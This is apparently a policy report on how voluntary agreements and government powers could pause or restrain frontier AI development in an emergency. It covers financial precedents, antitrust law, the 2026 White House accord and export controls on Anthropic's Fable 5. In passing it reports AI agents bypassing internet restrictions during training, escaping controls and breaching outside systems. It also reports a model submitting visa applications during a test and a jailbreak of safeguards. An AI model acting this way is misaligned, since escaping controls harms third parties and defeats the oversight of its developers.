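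The creditors also had some advantages over AI developers. They had the most to lose if LTCM collapsed, and everyone could see whether a firm had paid. The New York Fed was also more than a host, because it supervised some of the banks in the room. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that many people criticised the Fed's involvement even though no government funds were used. Fleming and Liu conclude that the country needed an established mechanism for such failures, rather than last-minute talks.

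### The Vienna Initiative, 2009

The Vienna Initiative is closer to a joint pause, because it asked western European banks to stay in central and eastern Europe when each was tempted to pull back. These banks owned much of the region's banking system. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments and investors feared that they would pull their money out. According to *Agreement with Banks Limits Crisis in Emerging Europe*, the banks themselves worried that uncertainty about what competitors would do put pressure on each of them to cut back or leave.

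Six banks wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20 on 27 November 2008 to ask for help, and the Vienna Initiative began the following February, according to *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism* (Glocker and Url, 2025). The initiative brought together the banks, their home governments, the governments of the countries where they lent, regulators and international lenders. Seventeen parent banks eventually signed letters promising to keep lending in particular countries and to support their subsidiaries there.

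Ralph De Haas and Peter Tabak describe the banks' commitments in a chapter of the European Investment Bank's history of the initiative. In Hungary, the banks promised to keep at least 95% of their September 2008 exposure (the money they had at stake). In Romania, they promised to keep all of their March 2009 exposure and to increase their subsidiaries' capital. Banks also signed separate letters for Bosnia-Herzegovina, Latvia and Serbia. The banks that signed held, on average, about 63% of the market in each country, so a bank deciding whether to stay could expect most of its competitors to stay too.

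In 2009, development banks committed €24.5 billion to a support plan. Glocker and Url explain that, to get access to this money, a bank had to sign a commitment letter, accept close monitoring and strengthen its capital. Because the initiative combined assurance with funding, it is hard to tell how much the promises alone would have achieved.

Later studies mostly found that signers lent more steadily than other banks. *Taming the herd*, a 2015 article by De Haas and three colleagues, used data on more than 350 banks in emerging Europe. It found that domestic and foreign banks both cut credit sharply during the crisis, but foreign banks in the initiative were relatively stable lenders. An earlier version, *Foreign Banks and the Vienna Initiative*, reached the same conclusion with data on 1,294 banks. It also found no evidence that signers kept their promises by withdrawing from countries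 without letters, a common fear at the time.

This comparison cannot prove that signing caused the difference, because banks chose whether to sign. Glocker and Url found that banks with weaker balance sheets were more likely to sign, which makes it harder to explain the result by financial strength. However, the signers may have been the banks that cared most about the region, and they might have stayed anyway. De Haas and Tabak say that most of the large banking groups continued to see it as a strategic market for growth.

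Glocker and Url also studied the share prices of 55 western European banks. During the crisis years, the typical volatility of the signers' shares more than tripled, while that of other banks active in the region almost doubled. Investors seemed to treat the signers as a single risky group. The initiative's measures weakened this herding, which suggests that public commitments reassured people outside the group as well as the banks.

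The promises did not reliably keep bank funding in place. In Romania, which had the most concrete pledges, all but three banking groups reduced their funding before they reaffirmed their commitments. Glocker and Url cite a 2015 study by Adams-Kane and colleagues which found that lending contracted despite the initiative. This is compatible with the other results, since signatories could have cut their lending by less than other banks did. *Vienna Initiative*, by the campaign group Bankwatch, is more critical. It points out that the scheme mobilised close to €33 billion of public money, yet western banks took about $35 billion out of eastern Europe in the third quarter of 2011 alone.

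The Vienna Initiative is still the better evidence that voluntary commitments can stop companies from rushing to leave a market. But the banks were probably in the easier version of the two-developer example. A bank that left while its competitors stayed would have avoided some losses but given up a market it wanted, whereas an AI developer that raced while its competitors paused might gain a lead they could never close.

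### Why competition law can deter a joint pause

AI developers have a legal problem that the banks in Vienna largely avoided by working with governments from the start. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Under the US Sherman Act, courts treat some agreements, including many to limit output, as per se violations, which are illegal whatever the companies' reasons. A joint pause in training or releasing models could look like one. Developers could argue that the pause was a safety standard, for which courts normally weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, but they could not be sure of winning.

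Companies that cooperate could face severe legal consequences. The law firm White & Case (2020) lists criminal prosecution, class actions for three times the damages, and joint and several liability, which can leave one company paying for harm that the whole group caused. In the two-developer example, if this risk lowers the value of a joint pause by slightly more than 1, pausing together is worth less than 3, and racing alone becomes the better choice even in the milder version. A body could persuade every developer that the others were trustworthy and still fail because the developers' lawyers advised them not to sign.

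### The defence under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law better known for its compulsory powers over industry, offers a way around this. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires the president first to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. The president or a delegate may then consult companies and approve an agreement between them. The Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce competition law, must take part in developing and monitoring the agreement.

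Companies that carry out an approved agreement get a defence against civil and criminal competition cases, though not blanket immunity. White & Case stress that the defence covers only companies that follow the required procedures. A body founded by the developers alone could not give them this protection. It would need a government sponsor, even if everything it asked of them was voluntary.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how long this can take. On 27 March 2020 the White House issued an executive order that opened the way for section 708 agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then drafted one on the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies and held a public meeting about it in May. Before such an agreement can take effect, its sponsor has to certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve its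 purpose. The medical supplies agreement took effect on 17 August, 143 days after the order. It was only a framework, so companies still needed more specific plans of action to work together under it.

A delay of that length would be too long for an emergency like the Hugging Face breach, which lasted days, and would outlast the one-month pause in Forethought's proposed convention. An AI agreement would therefore have to exist before the crisis, with plans ready for the developers to activate. The Energy Department adopted its own procedures for voluntary agreements in August 2025, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), and a department responsible for AI could presumably do the same before a crisis.

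It is less clear whether an AI pause fits the law. The FTC describes section 708 agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems that impair defence preparedness, whereas a pause would deliberately reduce production. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that presidents have properly used the Act for shortages of tangible goods, and that AI is not in short supply. She mainly criticises an order by President Biden that required developers to report to the government, so her argument does not apply directly to a voluntary agreement. But a customer or competitor suing over a pause could still use it.

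However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the Act defines national defence broadly enough to cover preparing for and responding to national emergencies. Mehra herself notes that the definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, which can be digital. An agreement to share warnings and suspend models that threaten power grids or banks would therefore be easier to defend than an open-ended pause on research. The Act would protect the companies only from American competition law, so developers that operate in Europe would also need the authorities there to tell them whether the agreement was lawful.

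## What have voluntary arrangements achieved in 2026?

American AI developers slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, but each did so alone. Their main joint commitment, the White House accord of 29 September, concerns audits and internal controls, and its reported terms do not include any slowdown.

### Pauses and pledges by the companies

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

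In September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation in which its most capable models could use tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

So a leading developer will sometimes stop without a government order or a promise from its rivals. But both companies were responding to trouble their own models had caused. A developer that pauses to prevent its next breach avoids lawsuits and embarrassment whatever its competitors do, so it has less need for the assurance a coordinating body could provide. Pausing self-accelerating research is harder because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. A company that pauses on its own also decides when to start again, and no outsider has to agree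 that it has fixed the problem.

The calls for coordination, including the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", went further than the pauses. In September Dario Amodei proposed three steps in an essay: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, also backed the call for pacing, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

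The matching pledges are a modest form of coordination, since one company's promise prompted a similar one from its main rival. The evaluators would resemble the auditors that Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to station inside developers, except that the companies would invite them in. However, admitting evaluators was the only one of the three steps that a company could take alone, and it need not take much time. Coordination on pace requires a second company to agree, and the accord that both men's companies signed 17 days after Amodei's essay did not include it.

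### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point text, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It fits on one page. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

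The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also said they would work to stop their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, clearly in response to the summer's breaches. Executives pledged to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

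The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty, though President Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which Basu takes to leave room for tougher federal rules.

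Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories. Both build AI models, but their absence may matter more because they also rent computing power to other developers. An emergency plan that relied on cutting off a training run at the data centre would probably need their help. No Chinese developer signed either, so even if every signatory complied fully, an American company would have no assurance about what DeepSeek was doing.

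The accord provides only limited assurance, even among its signatories. Audits could give each company some confidence that its rivals have decent internal controls, but the company would not learn from them whether a rival was about to start a much larger training run or would stop if asked.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. It is named after his preferred term for AI, which he had just ordered federal agencies to adopt. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

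The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That window closes on about 12 February 2027. The charter lets Wiles extend the work or move the Force's functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy that Politico obtained. One official therefore controls both the charter's sunset clause and any transfer of functions.

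The first meeting divided the work among four groups, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* described.

| Group | Leaders | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Accord implementation | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | Making sure that companies carry out the accord |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | A system for developers to warn the government |
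| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office | Risks to sectors such as energy and finance |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Coordination between the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies |

The Force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. Sacks is leading the study, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

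No reported provision of the charter lets the Force give orders to companies. Its task is to review AI risks and the existing channels for reporting incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The reported provisions include no budget, and the Force's four leaders all have other government jobs.

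The Force has some backup enforcement power through its members. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, and the FTC's chairman attends the Force's discussions about companies. But those agencies enforce laws, and a developer can break a promise in the accord without breaking a law.

The Justice Department created a parallel task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates the department's AI cases, recommends enforcement priorities and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its declared targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. That covers a thief who steals a model's weights more clearly than a developer whose agent escapes from a test. The National Law Review says that prosecutors may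 have to notify the task force before they open investigations or seek charges, which tends to slow cases down.

### A protocol for reporting incidents

Michael's reporting system is the most useful thing the Force could produce for an emergency. The White House wants developers to send the government early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (a jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such notices.

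The Force already had an incident to consider when it first met. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. That week the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. They had no penalty of their own to impose, but companies that depend on government goodwill may still have taken the warning seriously.

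Late reporting was a problem. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other developers had disclosed a series of incidents in which agents escaped their controls, often weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. At the task force's 12 November meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. The group also discussed how to let banks, energy companies and other critical businesses report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

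That fear could undermine a voluntary system. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor and exchange information about digital threats, but as of November it was due to expire in December. If the protection lapsed, lawyers might advise companies not to share the information the Force was requesting.

The planned system would also send warnings to the government, whereas in July Hugging Face needed to reach every developer that might have been responsible. Officials could pass a warning on and question all the developers at once. But to be useful in a three-day breach, the system would need people on duty and a deadline measured in hours, and the reported plans do not specify either.

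### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the signatories to turn the accord into dated tasks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended along with the other five companies. CNA listed what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same day, the companies will announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.
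- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards in place for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The dates improve on the one-page accord because outsiders can now tell when a company is late. The wording for the boards is weaker than the rest, since a company whose committee never met could claim that it had aimed to. The schedule is also tight. Auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, and a board that meets on the last day will be reviewing new standards.

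Nobody could judge compliance in early December, because the first deadline was still four weeks away. CNA's account did not name any company that had hired its auditor. Outsiders should be able to confirm the hiring fairly easily, but will find it harder to tell whether an auditor had enough access or whether managers acted on its findings. None of the reported milestones requires a company to publish those findings.

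### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of the arrangement can point to its speed. The Force held its first official meeting 16 days after the accord, and the minimum standards will be in place 124 days after the accord if the companies keep to the schedule. The section 708 agreement on medical supplies took 143 days. Congress would probably have taken much longer to pass a law.

Kupor also thinks a law could do harm. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that officials should not assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that have unintended consequences. The companies know far more than Congress about what their newest models can do, and they can revise an internal control in a week. Some voluntary oversight already works, at least in that companies take part. The Commerce Department manages reviews of new models, and Curi's sources said the reviews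 had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Kupor and other officials also argue that audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of ordinary government oversight. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so once an auditor has told a board about a dangerous flaw, the company takes a legal risk if it assures shareholders that all is well. A promise in the accord therefore has more force than its text alone would give it.

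But securities law protects investors, so a company that honestly warns them of a danger can carry on. Anthropic did roughly this in its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public. According to Basu, the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A board that read the same warning in an audit would have a reason to disclose it, but not necessarily to stop the work.

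The record of internal controls in 2026 is not encouraging either. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team will not help much if it reports to executives who brush aside its warnings. An outside auditor and an independent board committee could help if they hear about the warnings in time and are willing to confront management.

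Democrats in Congress raised a different objection. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or mainly publicity.

Trahan's point about durability seems stronger, because almost everything depends on the president and his staff. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his advisers disagree with one another. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development. Michael is building the reporting system, and Sacks is leading the risk study.

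The companies' board reviews are due by 31 January, only 12 days before the Force's window closes. If Wiles lets the Force lapse without transferring its work, the companies may still have their auditors, but no official will be specifically assigned to check whether the companies kept the accord.

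## Which legal powers could a government use in an AI emergency?

The Super Intelligence Force cannot give orders to AI companies, but other parts of the US government can. In June 2026, more than three months before the accord, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours. The department used export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of such controls against a specific frontier model.

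### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). About a day later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

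According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the danger. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison ran a script to see when his own access would end, and it lasted until 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived (Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

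Anthropic disputed the evidence. Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Rasser notes that it remained unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

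In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the case for the government. She argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious response was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This rule is reasonable when harm could spread within hours, but harder to defend if settling the merits takes weeks, as it did here.

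Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt essentially all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved partners.

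By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

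The order also affected OpenAI. In late June the company agreed, at the government's request, to limit the initial release of its new GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the administration. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, connect that decision to the action against Anthropic. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

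This is an example of backstop power, because officials could persuade OpenAI more easily after it had watched a rival lose its best product overnight. It also made voluntary evaluation seem less voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit models for government evaluation before release and expressly stated that it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic.

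### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

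Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore ended without a decision on whether the order was lawful.

There are good reasons to doubt that it was. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

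Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. The essay also questions whether using a hosted model is an export. The export rules treat "releasing" technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, but a Fable 5 user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

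The government could answer that access lets people copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay argues that this answer is unconvincing, because the rules on release to foreigners exempt compiled programs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from one to its source code. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

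Anthropic nevertheless obeyed within hours. A company facing possible criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue afterwards, so a legally doubtful power can still work for a few weeks. That may be long enough to deal with a breach or a dangerous jailbreak. But such a power is a poor basis for a pause of many months, because a longer order harms more people and gives them more time to sue.

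### The American powers compared

| Power | Who holds it | What it can compel | Speed | Duration | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A licence before foreigners receive controlled technology | Hours, in June 2026 | Until the department lifts them | Using a hosted model may not be an export |
| Emergency economic powers | President, often through the Treasury | An end to dealings that involve foreign interests | As soon as the president declares an emergency and issues an order | One year, renewable | Exemption for informational materials; courts may require clearer authority |
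| Defense Production Act: priorities and allocations | President, who has delegated them to six agencies | Priority for chosen contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Quick for one contract, untested for stopping AI work | While the order and the act remain in force | Nobody has used it to stop AI development |
| Defense Production Act: information demands | President, who has delegated them to the Commerce Department | Reports and records, by subpoena if necessary | About three months for the AI reporting ordered in 2023 | While the order and the act remain in force | Continuous peacetime reporting is unusual |
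| Supply-chain designation | Defence secretary | Exclusion of a company's products from military supply chains | No court approval needed first | Until the Pentagon withdraws it or a court blocks it | Officials generally reserve it for firms tied to foreign adversaries |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might fit hosted AI better than export law does. It covers more kinds of transaction, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already apply to some cloud services. However, the act's Berman Amendment bars controls on informational materials, which arguably include a model's answers.

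The Supreme Court also made IEEPA harder to apply to new purposes in February 2026, when it struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under the act. Rasser says that the decision centred on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to authorise clearly any executive action of great economic or political importance. The ruling was about tariffs, so it does not settle whether a president can restrict AI. But Legion used the same doctrine against the June order, and a developer could use it against almost any attempt to halt frontier AI under an old, general law.

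Many of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, but the administration was still using the act a year later. In October 2026 President Trump invoked section 303, which funds industrial capacity, to support fuel production, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). In November the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing firms, Newsroom America reported. Commerce has traditionally used section 705, the act's information power, for such surveys. The priority and information powers were therefore probably in force as well, though neither example proves it.

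The act's recent history offers little precedent for stopping AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used priority orders to get masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients sooner, not to stop a company from making something.

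A supply-chain designation can hurt a developer without making anyone safer. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth applied one to Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge paused the designation, but the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A divided panel of that court later let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

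The dispute did not stop Anthropic from building Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it made people suspicious of the government's motives in June. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personality conflicts. If a government uses its emergency powers in a quarrel with one company, others may be less willing to believe it in a real emergency.

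### Restricting access and stopping training

The June order restricted access to two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic from training the next one, although losing access to its best models may have slowed its researchers. Export controls apply more clearly to a model's weights than to its answers, so they could stop a developer from sending weights abroad, but not an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff.

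The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the US government power over the training of AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a president might try to use it to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or to order companies that do not meet them to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models. Either would be a more aggressive use of the act than any before, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

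CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests keeping the allocation power for extraordinary moments, such as a war or a decisive AI breakthrough by another country. In wartime, governments have gone further and requisitioned private property. But if a president used chip allocation to halt a training run, there would be a strong argument that Congress had never clearly approved that use. The order would also have to apply to companies that already had their chips.

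Information is easier to obtain. In October 2023, President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to order developers to report on their training runs, security measures and safety tests. The reporting began by late January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. Officials could use a similar order to learn that a dangerous run was under way, but they would need another power, or a voluntary agreement under section 708, to intervene.

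The Institute for Law & AI concludes that existing laws cannot support a complete system for overseeing frontier AI. One gap is that a rule about which customers can use a model doesn't cover internal tests, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaching Hugging Face during one. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the breach by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A law of this kind could establish who has the legal power to stop a model.

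### Europe's enforcement powers

The European Commission has a clearer legal basis. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can request that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

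These powers would have suited the dispute over Fable 5 better than an export letter, because the Commission could have asked for a particular safeguard without cutting off everyone's access. They are less suited to a three-day crisis, because the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can require measures against a systemic risk, and it may begin with a dialogue with the company. It can remove a model from the European market but not from the American one. The act also generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so Europe has no clear power to stop a training run either.

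Europe is stronger on early warning. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's binding duties. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault. Both deadlines are much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

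### China's four phases

China covers AI under its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI.

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Providers prepare for incidents before they happen.
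2. **Monitoring and early warning.** They watch continuously for signs of trouble, and the guidelines recommend automated monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model.
3. **Response and rescue.** They act quickly to contain an incident.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** They assess how well they responded.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so a provider can prepare a different response for each. American officials had no comparable scale when they received Amazon's report. Separate rules from 2023 give the Chinese state some control over models before their release. Providers of public models that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register them with regulators and pass a security assessment.

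However, Zhang and colleagues consider the system underdeveloped for catastrophic risks. Most existing rules concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require both dangerous-capability tests and safety policies like those of the leading developers. The four phases organise a response, but they do not specify when an official must halt a training run. The Chinese government could probably halt one anyway, since a developer there is less likely to win a court challenge.

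### Rasser's ladder of remedies

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the US government options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. He proposes a permanent AI security agency, built on CAISI, with a new legal power to impose temporary remedies based on what it finds.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
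| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on its use, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat emerged, it would conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the claim of a threat, and the agency would have to publish or record its finding in writing within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the order, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

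Three days is not long enough to evaluate a frontier model from scratch, but Rasser says the agency would only have to check a specific claim against tests it had already run. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five leading developers. In June, its staff could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models to check Anthropic's claim that those models could produce the same results. If the claim was right, the case belonged on the lowest rung, and users would have kept their access while Anthropic fixed the problem.

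CAISI would need more people to do this reliably. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

Critics fear that AI companies would capture such an agency, especially if it relied on private evaluators. Rasser replies that capture is already a problem. In June a company took a private report about a competitor to a cabinet secretary, and officials acted on it out of public view. He proposes to protect the agency through public funding instead of industry fees, several competing evaluators, rules on conflicts of interest, unclassified findings, and a sunset clause.

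These safeguards would help, but Rasser goes too far when he claims that the agency's risk of capture would be strictly lower than today's. A captured agency could favour the same companies for years, not just in one improvised decision, and its written findings would make the favouritism look respectable. The evaluators would also depend on a few developers for access and expertise. Anthropic is already drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Scores would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. The agency could use this scale to choose a rung, but it should not give the companies the final say on scoring their own models.

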